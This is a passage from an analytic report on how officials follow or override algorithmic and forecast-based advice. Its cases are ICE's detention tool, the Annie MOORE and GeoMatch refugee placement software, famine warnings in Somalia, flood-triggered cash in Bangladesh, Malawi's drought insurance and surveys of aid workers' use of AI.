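United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a tool that recommends whether to detain or release people who may face deportation. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* describes a 2015 government review, which found that officers overrode nearly 22% of the tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. From these rates alone, a manager might conclude that officers had learned to trust the tool or had stopped checking it.

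But the tool's recommendations had also moved closer to officers' decisions. Koulish and Calvo (2019) use data on 1.4 million detention cases from 2012 to 2016 in *The Human Factor* and conclude that officers' preferences explain the changes to the tool. Koulish and Evans (2021) show in *Punishing With Impunity* that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. When an agency changes its tool to match what staff already do, overrides fall even if no officer becomes more deferential.

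The overall rate also doesn't show which recommendations officers overrode. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that before 2017, they overrode well over half of recommendations to release but almost none of those to detain. By contrast, judges in one study of criminal courts overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

The overall override rate can be misleading. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 900 of 1,000 people and release for 100. Officers override 60 of the release recommendations and 1 of the detention recommendations, for an overall rate of 6.1%. The agency then changes the tool to recommend detention for everyone, and officers still override about 1 in 900 of those recommendations. The rate falls to about 0.1% because the tool no longer gives the advice officers dislike, even though they are no more willing to accept it than before.

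On 5 June 2017, ICE changed its risk assessment tool so that it no longer recommended release. The tool could still recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compares decisions shortly before and after that date. Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have become more dangerous in that short time, so the new advice almost certainly caused most of the fall.

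This is much stronger evidence of reliance than a low override rate because it shows how officers treated similar people under different advice. Officers released some of them when the tool recommended it, and mostly detained them when it did not. As in Kentucky, the recommendation affected decisions independently of any new information about risk. Whether this was over-reliance depends on how the people ICE would previously have released would have behaved if freed, which can't be observed for those it detained.

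*Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests that officers might have almost never overridden recommendations to detain because they lacked independence, so the low override rate also doesn't show that they believed the tool. Unlike judges, they work for the agency that sets the tool's rules, and they may have understood the change as an instruction. The paper notes that after June 2017 officers overrode recommendations to detain slightly more often, but supervisors also became more likely to overrule their decisions to release someone. An officer who expects her supervisor to reverse a release has little reason to recommend one, even if she has read the file carefully.

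## Software that recommends where to place refugees

Refugee placement is closer to humanitarian work than bail or child protection decisions are, because charities decide where many new arrivals to the United States will live. In the Netherlands and Switzerland, however, public authorities decide. A placement officer also has far more options than a judge who can only detain or release. To override a recommendation sensibly, the officer needs to know how much worse the alternative would be for this family and for families who arrive later.

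### How officers and software choose a place

In the United States, nine charities meet every week or two to divide up the refugees whom the government has cleared for arrival. One of them, HIAS, then sends each of its families to a local partner; it had between 16 and 24 partners from 2014 to 2019. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains that families with relatives in the country go to live near them, while the rest can go anywhere with room. Each partner can take a limited number of refugees a year, and some lack interpreters for certain languages or support for single parents.

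In the Netherlands, the government's reception agency, COA, assigns refugees with a residence permit to one of 35 labour-market regions and to a municipality there, which must offer them a home. *Een passende plek voor statushouders?* (2024), by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, WODC, reports that the refugees cannot choose where to live. Since 2016, COA has tried to pick places where refugees have the best chance of work or education. It must also fill each municipality's quota, and ministers described doing both as a complex puzzle when they reported to the lower house of parliament.

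HIAS has used a tool called Annie MOORE since 2017. COA is testing another, GeoMatch, which comes from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. Both tools work in two steps:

1. A statistical model learns from the records of earlier refugees and estimates each new arrival's chance of finding work in each place.
2. An optimisation program assigns families to places so that total predicted employment is as high as possible. It keeps families together and respects the limits on places.

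The tools define employment differently. Annie estimates how many family members will have a job soon after arrival. American agencies must report who is working after 90 days, and *Human-Centric Decision Support Tools* (Ahani and Trapp, 2021) describes this as the only widely available measure of integration there. The Dutch version of GeoMatch estimates the chance that at least one family member will have any job during the first year, according to *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026).

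The choice of measure can change the recommendation. In an invented example, a husband has a 50% chance of finding work in one town and his wife has a 5% chance, while in a second town each has a 30% chance. The second town scores higher on Annie's measure, with 0.60 expected jobs against 0.55. If the two chances are independent, the first town scores higher on the Dutch measure, because the chance that at least one of them finds work is 52.5% there and 51% in the second. An officer who chose the second town would be overriding GeoMatch's recommendation but following Annie's.

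### Projected gains

The best-known figures for these tools are projections. The Immigration Policy Lab reports that in tests on historical data, its algorithm improved refugees' employment prospects by 40% in the United States and 75% in Switzerland. In these tests, researchers take refugees who have already arrived, have the algorithm hypothetically assign them to places, and use the model to predict how many would have found work there.

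Results in practice could be lower than projected, because the projection assumes that officers follow the recommendations. Its predictions also contain errors, and an algorithm that picks the best of many places will tend to pick those where the model has overestimated how well people would do. In the past, officers may have sent people to a town for reasons missing from the data, such as a job offer, in which case similar people without an offer would do less well there.

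COA's stated goal is more modest. A project document found by Alajak and colleagues aims to raise first-year employment by four percentage points, or one-third of the starting level, which implies a rise from about 12% to 16%. A one-third increase would be valuable, but most refugees would still be without work in their first year.

Only a comparison of refugees placed with and without a tool can show whether it raises employment in practice. In Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, GeoMatch's developers mention randomised trials and current pilots with the Swiss and Dutch governments, but they give no trial results. The published tests of Annie are also simulations. Ahani and colleagues assume the model's predictions are correct when they compare ways of assigning families, and they note that the effect in practice will depend on how HIAS staff use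 the tool.

### What an officer sees when she moves a family

Annie shows each local partner as a blue tile, with the families it would receive as green tiles inside it. An officer who disagrees with a placement can drag the family's tile elsewhere. In the version Ahani and Trapp describe, as she moves the tile over other places, the program updates the family's score and the total at the top of the screen, which is the expected number of refugees with jobs. The tile then turns grey, or red if the new place lacks a service the family needs. She can lock the placement and ask the program to rearrange everyone else around it.

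An officer can lock in a placement even if the program has marked it as a mismatch. For example, the program may warn that nobody at a local partner speaks a family's language, when the officer knows that staff there speak a similar one the family would understand. The officer would be right to override this warning, because the program lacks that information. Some of HIAS's past placements broke the program's compatibility rules, so staff do treat the rules as flexible, but the records do not show how often they were right.

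This display shows an officer how much her override would lower expected employment. Hotline workers in Allegheny County had no comparable estimate for their overrides. A small advantage elsewhere is enough to justify moving a family if the move lowers expected employment by 0.02 jobs, but the officer needs a better reason if it lowers it by 0.4. The estimate is only useful if it includes the losses to everyone affected, and Annie's original display left out the families who had not yet arrived.

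### Why the immediate score is misleading

Early versions of these tools were greedy: they maximised employment for the current group of refugees and ignored later ones. Many families scored highest in the same town, although some would have done almost as well elsewhere. The greedy method filled that town early in the year, partly with families who gained little from being there, and left no room for later arrivals who would have gained a lot.

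For example, suppose a refugee named Yusuf arrives this week, when Town A has one place left and Town B has plenty, and another named Mariam will arrive next month.

| Chance of finding work | Town A (one place left) | Town B (many places) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yusuf | 50% | 45% |
| Mariam | 60% | 20% |

An officer who looks only at Yusuf's scores will send him to Town A. Mariam must then go to Town B, and the expected total is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 jobs. If the officer sends Yusuf to Town B instead, his chance of a job falls by five percentage points but Mariam's rises by 40, and the expected total is 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 jobs.

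The newer version of Annie handles this by estimating how much future employment the agency would lose by using a place now, then subtracting that loss from the immediate score. If Mariam is certain to arrive, using the last place in Town A would lose 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 jobs, while using a place in Town B would lose none because there are plenty. Yusuf's adjusted score is therefore 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 in Town A and 0.45 in Town B, so the tool recommends Town B. For a family of four, Annie would subtract the loss four times because the family would use four places.

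Nobody knows who will arrive next month, so Annie simulates the rest of the year several times, drawing at random from refugees who arrived in the past six months. In each simulation, it calculates how much one more place in each town would add to total employment. It uses the average as the value of saving a place in that town. This value falls as someone like Mariam becomes less likely to arrive. If her chance of arriving were 10%, saving the place in Town A would be worth only 0.04 jobs, and Yusuf should have it. In this example, saving the place is worthwhile only if her chance is above 12.5%.

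Ahani and colleagues tested this on HIAS arrivals from 2014 to 2019. They compared each method with the best assignment possible if all the year's arrivals were known in advance. The greedy method reached 89 to 92% of that assignment's total in every year except 2018, and pricing reached 98 to 99%. The greedy method's shortfall was between 50 and 100 jobs a year. When half of the refugees had arrived, it had only about a fifth of the most valuable capacity left. In 2018, arrivals filled only 48% of the places, and the greedy method did about as well as pricing.

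The new version of Annie colours each placement by its adjusted score, because Ahani and colleagues worried that showing only immediate scores would encourage staff to use up good places and leave later arrivals worse off. Green means that the placement adds more employment than it takes away from later arrivals, red means the opposite, and darker shades mean larger amounts. When an officer picks up a family to override its placement, every town takes on the colour it would have for that family, so the officer can quickly find the alternative that loses the least employment.

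The immediate score still appears as a number. For Yusuf, the officer would see a higher number for Town A but a darker green for Town B. Both towns would be green, because Town A's adjusted score is also above zero, so she would need to compare the shades. Someone in a hurry could easily go by the number. The designers have not reported a test of whether staff understand the colours or make better overrides with them. Printing the loss from the override (0.35 jobs here) might be clearer.

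### When the officer knows more about arrivals

The prices can be wrong if the forecast of arrivals is wrong. In the financial year 2017, the incoming Trump administration cut refugee admissions, and arrivals came to only 65% of the original capacity. A version of the algorithm based on a forecast of 91% saved good places for people who never came. In the simulation, it achieved 95% of the best possible employment. Using the late official revision of the figures would have raised this to 97%.

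After the November 2016 election, HIAS staff expected trouble, and by January they knew of specific plans to cut admissions. The official figures changed only in March. Annie therefore lets staff enter their own forecast of arrivals. The forecast changes the value Annie assigns to keeping a place free for later arrivals, so it affects the recommendations for every family at once. This uses staff's knowledge better than correcting placements one at a time, because if few arrivals are expected, there is the same reason to use the good places for all the current families. But a wrong forecast would also affect all of them, and a log of individual overrides would not reveal it.

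### What officers do with the advice

Much less is known about officers' decisions than about the algorithms. According to Stanford University, the developers of GeoMatch train officers in what the tool can and cannot take into account, and officers may accept, change or ignore any recommendation. The developers also analyse when officers follow the advice, but their account gives no override rate for any country. Ahani and Trapp report that a related tool, which assigns university students to projects abroad, saved about two months, but they give no comparable figure for refugee placement.

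Staff at one American agency showed the developers that GeoMatch left out recent placements. The staff were trying not to send too many families to one place in a short time, because local services could not cope, and they kept count in a separate spreadsheet. The developers then added recent placements to the screen. Until then, an officer had good reason to reject a recommendation if the town had just received several families.

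*Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), COA's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a list of algorithms in public use, says that an employee receives the three most suitable regions, considers the refugee's social network and wishes, and makes the decision. COA records the reason if the employee chooses another region. It also checks every month how many recommendations employees follow, but the register does not give the results.

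In the process Alajak and colleagues describe, an employee interviews the refugee, receives GeoMatch's three suggestions, and may add up to three more regions. A separate decision-maker then picks from the combined list. If the employee adds nothing, the decision-maker can choose only among GeoMatch's suggestions, and the choice will count as following the tool regardless of what either person thinks of the suggestions. COA would therefore need to track how often employees add a region as well as how often the final choice matches one of GeoMatch's suggestions.

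Employees also see the software's suggestions before they draft their own, so COA has no record of their unaided judgment. It could get one by asking them, in a random sample of cases, to write down a region before they see the software's suggestion.

### The dispute over the Dutch pilot

The main criticism of the pilot comes from Alajak and colleagues in Utrecht. They worked with journalists at the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money and obtained 35 documents through freedom-of-information requests. They did not interview officers or refugees, so their evidence is more about the system's design than its use.

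Some of the critics' objections to the target and data are convincing. A refugee who works for one day in the first year counts as a success, but an official Dutch measure of well-being defines employment as at least 12 hours a week for six months. COA's entry in the Algorithm Register lists taxable income as a second target, which might address part of this problem, but the critics describe only the yes-or-no measure. The model also has no data on current job vacancies in each region, and its training data leave out refugees who moved to another region, as about 20% of refugees in the Netherlands do. If people often leave because they can't find work, the model will overestimate refugees' chances of finding work in the regions they left.

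Alajak and colleagues' claim that the tool discriminates is less certain. They examined charts showing which facts most influenced the predictions in each region. Age, sex, country of origin and language ranked high, while experience in particular industries ranked low. A consultancy that assessed the system for COA had also warned that country of birth and language can act as proxies for ethnicity.

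But a fact can have a large effect on predictions without changing where anyone goes. If men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to find work in every region, sex would rank high in every chart but would not affect which region was best for a given person. The charts also split work experience into many separate industries, which can make each one look unimportant. A better test would be to remove the sensitive facts, run the assignment again, and see who moves to a worse region. Alajak and colleagues suggest that future research study the results without these facts.

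They also cite a footnote in which the developers estimate the yearly public savings at €5.3 million, or €4.5 million if the software does not use sensitive data such as religion and ethnicity. They see this as evidence that ethnic profiling is central to the business case. However, the Algorithm Register says that COA uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for discrimination. If so, COA gave up the extra €0.8 million in estimated savings, although it still uses country of origin and mother tongue.

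Another objection, made by Alajak in Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, is that someone with even a slightly better chance of earning more in an area will get the place there, so people with poor prospects end up where prospects are poor. Yusuf's case shows why a refugee might object, since the tool would send him to his second-best town to benefit a stranger. When places are scarce, though, any rule will disappoint somebody. The optimisation favours whoever gains most from a place, which could be a person with weak prospects. Someone with a 30% chance in Town A and 5% in Town B would get the place in Town A ahead of someone with 70% and 60%, because the first person gains 25 percentage points and the second gains 10. Whether GeoMatch sends disadvantaged people to worse regions therefore depends on the data, and the critics did not have the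 placement records needed to find out.

The critics also object that COA agreed not to show employees the charts, which they say leaves employees unable to challenge the tool's reasoning or explain it to refugees. Employees need a way to spot bad advice, but charts of what matters across a whole region would not show why the tool recommended that region for one family. A short list of what the tool leaves out, such as current vacancies and friends nearby, would probably help more.

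Public accounts of the dispute go further than the evidence. Utrecht University quotes the researchers as saying that human oversight is "eliminated altogether", but their article describes employees who add regions and a person who makes the final choice. The researchers instead document that these people have too little information to oversee the tool well. Schot and Davidson (2025) reported the investigation for Follow the Money under the headline *Big data belooft statushouder betere baankans, maar tegenovergestelde blijkt* (big data promises refugees a better chance of a job, but the opposite turns out to be true). The research article does not measure how many refugees found work, so it cannot support that claim.

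In its Algorithm Register description from August 2024, more than a year before the criticism appeared, COA said that an employee makes the decision and that there are monthly checks for discrimination. Speaking for the developers, Stanford University cites several stages of outside audits before the pilot and regular reviews of results for different groups. These assurances only partly answer the criticism, because one of those assessments had warned about stand-ins for ethnicity. Figures on placements and overrides for each group would answer it better.

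### When employment is not the only aim

Suppose GeoMatch estimates that a widow has a 40% chance of finding work in one region and a 30% chance in another, where her sister lives. The officer believes both figures and chooses the second region because the widow has small children and knows nobody else in the country. The officer has overridden the tool, but she isn't under-relying on it, because she accepts its employment estimates and disagrees only that employment should decide the case. COA's policy is that employees should consider social networks, so she may be doing what her agency wants.

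If she instead chose the second region because she thought the widow was more likely to find work there, perhaps through the sister's employer, she and the tool would be predicting the same thing. COA could then check over many similar cases which predictions were more accurate. The two reasons can overlap. Ahani and colleagues use a separate model for refugees who already have relatives or friends in the United States, because those connections affect how they find work.

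The same distinction matters for judging officers' past decisions. In the simulations, Annie's pricing method beat HIAS's actual placements in every year. In 2019, staff seem to have reserved some valuable places that nobody used, which looks like a mistake. In 2016, they used nearly all of the valuable places but got less predicted employment from them. Some of that gap may be due to poor judgment, and some may be due to placing people near a hospital or a religious community. The comparison counts only jobs, so it treats both as losses.

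Recording reasons, as COA does, could help if the records separated doubts about the prediction from other aims. An officer who dislikes the tool could still cite a relative in almost any case, so the agency should compare her choices with those of officers who see no recommendation. If those officers place people near relatives much less often than she does, the family tie is probably not her only reason.

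The display may also affect how officers weigh these aims. Annie highlights relatives and linked families with a yellow border, but it shows a number only for employment. In the original version, the total at the top of the screen fell when an officer moved a family away from its best match, which could discourage officers from making an exception the family would welcome. The Immigration Policy Lab has developed a way for GeoMatch to include people's preferences in the assignment. If an agency used it, officers would have less need to override the tool on a family's behalf, and the remaining overrides would be better evidence of whether officers rely too little on its predictions.

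## Crisis forecasts and pre-agreed funding triggers

Unlike a placement officer, who decides about one family at a time, a donor that receives a famine warning has to decide whether to send money to a whole region before the disaster is visible. If the donor ignores a correct warning, help arrives too late to prevent much of the harm, and if it follows a wrong one, it spends money that another crisis may need. All the cases in this section are humanitarian, and none of the forecasts came from machine learning. Analysts wrote the warnings about Somalia, hydrological models predicted the floods in Bangladesh, and a fairly simple model of rainfall and crops determined an insurance payout in Malawi.

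### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

Two units monitored hunger in Somalia: the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States funds, and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization manages. Their analysts combined rainfall forecasts with data on harvests, food prices, livestock and malnutrition. *2011 famine in South Somalia* (Nur, Busili and colleagues) lists the warnings by date, and *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports the funding.

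| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns that La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, could damage harvests and pasture |
| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET advises that early support for livelihoods could reduce the harm |
| 26 January 2011 | FSNAU reports failed crops and a severe water shortage |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of possible famine in parts of the south if the next rains fail |
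| 6 May 2011 | FEWS NET reports that the April rains were poor |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas; funding for its Somalia appeal stands at $309 million |
| 20 August 2011 | Funding reaches $625 million |
| 3 February 2012 | The UN declares the famine over |

The two units issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings before the famine declaration, yet donors gave more in the month after it than in the seven months before. The famine killed an estimated 258,000 people, according to *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013).

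FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes the warnings as notable for their timeliness, quantity and quality. The forecasters were judging their own work, but anyone can check the dated alerts. The most important is the *East Africa Food Security Alert* (2011), issued on 15 March. The alert's most likely scenario was that the March to May rains would be 60 to 80% of average across much of the eastern Horn of Africa. In the worst case, they would be less than half of average and famine could occur in parts of southern Somalia.

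The analysts did not say how likely the worst case was, so a donor could not tell whether they thought the chance of famine was 5% or 40%. But even a donor who doubted that famine was coming had good reason to pay, because the analysts expected food shortages to remain critical until at least May or June even with average rains, and they judged existing aid programmes inadequate.

### Disbelief, blame and politics

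Some of the delay may have come from doubt about the forecast. Hillbruner, a FEWS NET specialist, told the journalist Tatalović that the agency had been very confident about poor rains in late 2010 but saw only an increased likelihood of poor rains the following spring. Seal and Bailey mention that donors had difficulty with probabilities and lacked definite forecasts of deaths. Somalia was also in permanent crisis. One aid worker told Bailey that its map was "painted red every year". A map that is always red makes a worse year harder to notice, much as frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore an automated system.

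Other warning systems gave less alarming assessments, which may have made at least one major donor uncertain. However, Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, thinks decision-makers more likely used the disagreement as an excuse for delay, because the overall signal was clear enough for them to act much earlier.

Officials who believed a warning could also have reasons to wait. An official who funded a response to a crisis that never came could lose her job for wasting public money, while one who waited for certainty could expect no punishment. Successful early action brought little reward, because it was hard to prove that a crisis had been prevented rather than exaggerated. In Kentucky, recommendations may have protected judges from blame for lenient bail decisions. Famine forecasts gave donor officials little such protection, so fear of blame discouraged them from following the advice.

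Politics and law were a different obstacle. The armed Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas where famine developed, and Western governments wanted to keep aid from reaching it. Under American law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached the group. Funding for south-central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, left the area in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and allegations that aid was being diverted, and al Shabaab then banned it from returning. Agencies did not increase their appeal before famine was declared, because they thought donors' policies made more money politically unrealistic.

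A government that puts counter-terrorism ahead of famine prevention may fully accept the forecast, so its inaction is poor evidence of algorithm aversion or any distrust of forecasts. The placement officer who sends a widow to live near her sister may likewise accept the tool's employment estimate, although the consequences here were far worse. Seal and Bailey point out that the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities still had some access, so early funding could have paid for some help, even if, as some analysts argue, so few agencies could reach the area that famine might have been unavoidable.

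Al Shabaab can explain only part of the delay. The same drought caused a food crisis in Ethiopia and Kenya, where there was also too little early action despite accurate warnings. Bailey reports that agencies in Kenya hoped later rains would improve matters. This suggests incentives and wishful thinking delayed the response even where aid workers did not face Somalia's legal and military obstacles.

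After giving too little weight to forecasts the year before, donors responded much faster to warnings about the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, in late 2011 and 2012. This doesn't necessarily mean they had learned to use forecasts, because they may have been responding mainly to public pressure. The European Commission and at least two large charities spoke publicly of possible famine, while FEWS NET expected the worst-hit areas to reach "Crisis", two levels below famine on the standard scale, and thought parts of the Horn of Africa were in a worse condition. Bailey attributes the quick response at least partly to shame over Somalia.

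### How a funding trigger works

Donors in 2011 behaved as though they would pay only once a famine was declared. Under the official classification, a famine means acute malnutrition above 30%, more than two deaths per 10,000 people a day, and extreme food shortages, so people had to be dying already before one could be declared.

A funding trigger moves the threshold to an earlier point and settles the response in advance. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, describe its three parts:

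1. Agencies choose a forecast and a threshold, such as a predicted river level.
2. They agree what to do when the forecast crosses it, including who will receive help.
3. A fund sets aside the money, so that nobody has to appeal for it once the threshold is crossed.

People still make most of the important judgments, but they make them months earlier, when there is time to argue about evidence and no television coverage to influence them. They decide how much risk justifies spending, which losses matter and which households come first. Once a forecast crosses the agreed threshold, an official who releases the money is carrying out an agreement, so she has less to fear if the disaster does not come.

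The UN tested this approach on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020, using two thresholds. The first started preparations if hydrological models gave a more than 50% chance that the river's flow would, for three days in a row, exceed a level expected once in five years. The forecast crossed that threshold on 4 July, and WFP began telephoning households to check their details. The second released the money when the water level was forecast to rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger mark. The forecast reached that level on 11 July.

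WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53) each to 23,434 households, enough for roughly two weeks of food. More than half received it on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauge. In the severe floods of 2019, money from the same UN fund reached households about 100 days after the peak.

WFP had to make some crude choices to act quickly. It had a list of 40,000 households and contacted 38,000, but it paid only through bKash, one of 16 mobile-money services. Even with a correct forecast and severe flooding, intended recipients without a working bKash account got nothing.

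### What early cash achieved

That exclusion gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, they surveyed by telephone 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 from the same lists that lacked an active bKash account. Households that received the cash were more likely to have moved family members and livestock to safety and to have bought food before the flood, and they lost fewer assets. Their children were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and the respondents' life satisfaction was 18.7% higher.

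The effect on hunger during the flood is less certain. In a later survey of a smaller sample, households that received the cash were 62% less likely to recall going a whole day without food. An earlier version of the study, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), reported that they were 36% less likely. Both figures suggest a substantial benefit, but people were recalling events from months before.

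The study was not randomised. People who keep a payment account active may be better organised or better off in ways the survey missed, and the study had no measurements from before the flood. Cash recipients were slightly better educated (51% had no schooling, compared with 53% of the others). Pople and colleagues adjusted for education and compared households within the same small areas, which makes the result more credible, but hidden differences may remain.

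The comparison was also between early cash and no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. The researchers acknowledge this in their writing for the Center for Global Development, but they also found that receiving the cash one day earlier relative to the local flood peak slightly improved adults' food consumption three months later, which is some evidence that timing matters. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* describes a separate Red Cross evaluation that comes closer to testing the effect of timing. It compared 222 households that received early cash with 222 that received only the usual aid after the flood. Anticipation Hub reports that the early cash helped people evacuate and protect their health and productive assets, but the groups were small and this evaluation was not randomised either.

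Neither evaluation tests whether the threshold was set at the right level. The flood came, so following the forecast was right that time, but one success doesn't show how often the forecasts give false alarms. Agencies can estimate that rate from past forecasts and river records, because aid money doesn't affect whether the river floods. Forecasts of food crises are harder to evaluate. If early aid prevents a famine, a correct warning can look like a false alarm, which is a form of the selective labels problem.

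### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose early help for a district costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of losses if a severe flood came. A false alarm wastes $1 million. A missed flood costs $4 million, the $5 million of avoidable losses minus the $1 million the agency did not spend. The agency should act when the chance of a flood is greater than:

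cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crisis) = 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

If early help would prevent only $2 million of losses, a missed flood costs $1 million and the threshold for acting rises to 50%. The same forecast can therefore justify action in one district but not in another.

Suppose the agency has 40 seasons of reliable forecasts. In 20 seasons the forecast chance of a flood was 10%, and there were 2 floods. In 10 seasons it was 30%, and there were 3. In the other 10 it was 70%, and there were 7. The last two columns show the agency's spending plus the losses it failed to prevent.

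| When the agency acts | False alarms | Missed floods | Total cost if help prevents $5 million | Total cost if help prevents $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 12 | $60 million | $24 million |
| Only at 70% | 3 | 5 | $35 million | $20 million |
| At 30% or 70% | 10 | 2 | $30 million | $24 million |
| Every season | 28 | 0 | $40 million | $40 million |

With $5 million at stake, the best rule produces ten false alarms in 20 activations. An auditor who counted only the false alarms would conclude that the agency trusted the forecasts too much, but a stricter rule would have cost $5 million more. With $2 million at stake, the stricter rule is better.

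Bailey cites cost estimates for real droughts from a study for the British government. In Wajir, Kenya, early action would cost $85 million and an emergency response $257 million. If early action made the emergency response unnecessary, it would be worth paying for whenever the risk of a crisis was above 33%. In southern Ethiopia, where the costs are $209 million and $1,614 million, the threshold would be 13%. Bailey concludes that donors could pay for three mistaken early responses in Wajir, or eight in southern Ethiopia, for the price of one emergency response. That slightly overstates the margin, because donors must also pay for early action in the year a crisis comes. In Wajir, they would break even with about two false alarms for every real crisis.

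These thresholds are based only on the cost of aid. Including deaths would lower them, while assuming that early action prevents only half of the emergency bill would double them. Cash for a very poor household still does some good if the river stays low, so a false alarm wastes less than the amount paid. If $0.6 million of the $1 million in the first example would do good even without a flood, the threshold falls from 20% to about 9%. Preparations such as checking telephone numbers cost less than the payments, which is a reason to start them at a lower probability. A fund with a fixed budget also has a reason to set a higher threshold, because money spent in June on a flood that may not come might be needed in August.

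### When the trigger is wrong

A pre-agreed rule keeps hesitation from overriding a forecast, even when the forecast is wrong. Malawi had this problem with African Risk Capacity, an insurance scheme for African governments. Bailey described the scheme in 2013, when it was still a proposal, as a way for governments to get early money based on rainfall indices and to share drought risk across the continent.

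Malawi had bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity for the 2015–16 growing season. The president declared a state of disaster over the drought in April 2016, and the government later estimated that about 6.5 million people would need food aid. But the insurer's model put the number of people affected far too low to trigger a payout, because it assumed that farmers were growing a slower-maturing maize than most had planted. The timing of rain matters as much as the total, so a model with the wrong growing season can miss a dry spell that ruins the crop. After reviewing the model, African Risk Capacity agreed to pay about $8 million in November, some seven months after the declaration.

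This was an unusual kind of over-reliance. Officials in Malawi depended on the model because the contract made its estimate decisive, even though they did not believe it and had better evidence from the ground. Automation bias cannot explain the delay, and training officials to be more sceptical would not have shortened it. The mistake was made at the design stage, in specifying what farmers grew.

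### Who may overrule a trigger

The cases of Somalia and Malawi seem to support opposite rules. Letting donors block a payment whenever they doubt the forecast could bring back the delays of 2011 in Somalia, but if nobody can correct the model, a wrong crop assumption can hold up aid for months, as in Malawi.

One answer is to let officials override the trigger to release money when the model misses a crisis, but not to withhold money once the forecast crosses the threshold. This suits a fund whose donors fear delay more than waste. It would suit an insurer less well, because a government has an interest in claiming that the model missed a crisis, and the insurer would have to raise its premiums to cover such claims.

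Limiting overrides to factual errors would be safer. An official could stop or start a payment by showing that a river gauge was broken or that the model had the wrong crop, but not because she felt the rains would recover. Agencies should make most of these checks before the season begins. Asking farmers what they had planted would have found Malawi's problem much more cheaply than reviewing the model after the harvest had failed. The agreement could also name a second source of evidence, such as a household survey, and set a deadline for resolving any conflict between it and the model.

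Phased funding would reduce the need for overrides. Bailey proposes first funding help that is useful whether or not the crisis comes, then releasing more money as the evidence improves. In Somalia, donors could have made a first payment after the alert of 15 March and a larger one after the report of poor rains on 6 May. Each decision would have put less money at risk than a single large commitment in March. But under any trigger, the threat of prosecution would have remained and al Shabaab would still have refused to admit WFP.

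### What better forecasts could change

Donors told Bailey that they respond more to malnutrition and deaths than to failed rains, and one dismissed a February 2011 FEWS NET warning as "not useful to unlock resources". A machine learning model that forecast deaths with a stated probability might answer that complaint. But it would do little to ease officials' fear of wasting money, and Bailey expected technical progress to widen the gap between warning and action if incentives stayed the same. A more accurate forecast is likely to help most where an agreement already ties funding to it.

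Replacing the model in such an agreement would also require resetting the threshold. If an old model's 50% forecasts came true half the time and a new model's came true 70% of the time, keeping the threshold at 50% would make the fund miss crises it had agreed to pay for. Hidden assumptions could also be harder to find. In Malawi, a reviewer could compare the type of maize the model assumed with the type farmers were growing, but a model that has learned from past harvests may not specify a crop at all.

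Whether analysts would follow a machine-learning forecast is a separate question from whether donors would pay. The warnings in Somalia came from analysts' own judgment, so they are not evidence of how analysts would respond to a model. An early-warning unit could test this with the judge-advisor design, recording analysts' forecasts before and after they see the model's. Malnutrition surveys a few months later would show which revisions were improvements, at least in districts where aid had not altered the outcome.

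## Surveys and interviews with aid workers and caseworkers

Override records and field trials show what officials did with a tool's advice, but seldom why. A screener who rejects a high score may know something about the family or may dislike the software, and the log looks the same either way. Researchers have therefore asked staff directly. In humanitarian work, they have run two large surveys and a set of interviews, mostly about AI in general. In public services, the most detailed evidence comes from one American child-protection hotline, where researchers also watched staff work.

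### What the humanitarian surveys counted

The larger survey is the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025), produced with Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that makes digital tools for aid work. It received answers from 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. The survey was open to anyone who felt connected to the humanitarian sector, and the organisers advertised it through their own networks, social media and newsletters. About 46% of respondents worked in sub-Saharan Africa, and 67% were men.

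Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation but did not respond. The organisers think their respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than most aid workers, because many came through an online learning platform. The survey report discloses that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for humanitarian work. The survey is good evidence that many aid workers in many countries use AI, but its percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole workforce.

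Parkinson (2026), in *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?*, gives the results of a follow-up in January 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 2,539 | 1,729 |
| Use AI daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Say AI has improved efficiency | 47% | 65% |
| Say AI has improved decision-making | 38% | 54% |
| Say their organisation has widely integrated AI | 8% | 9% |
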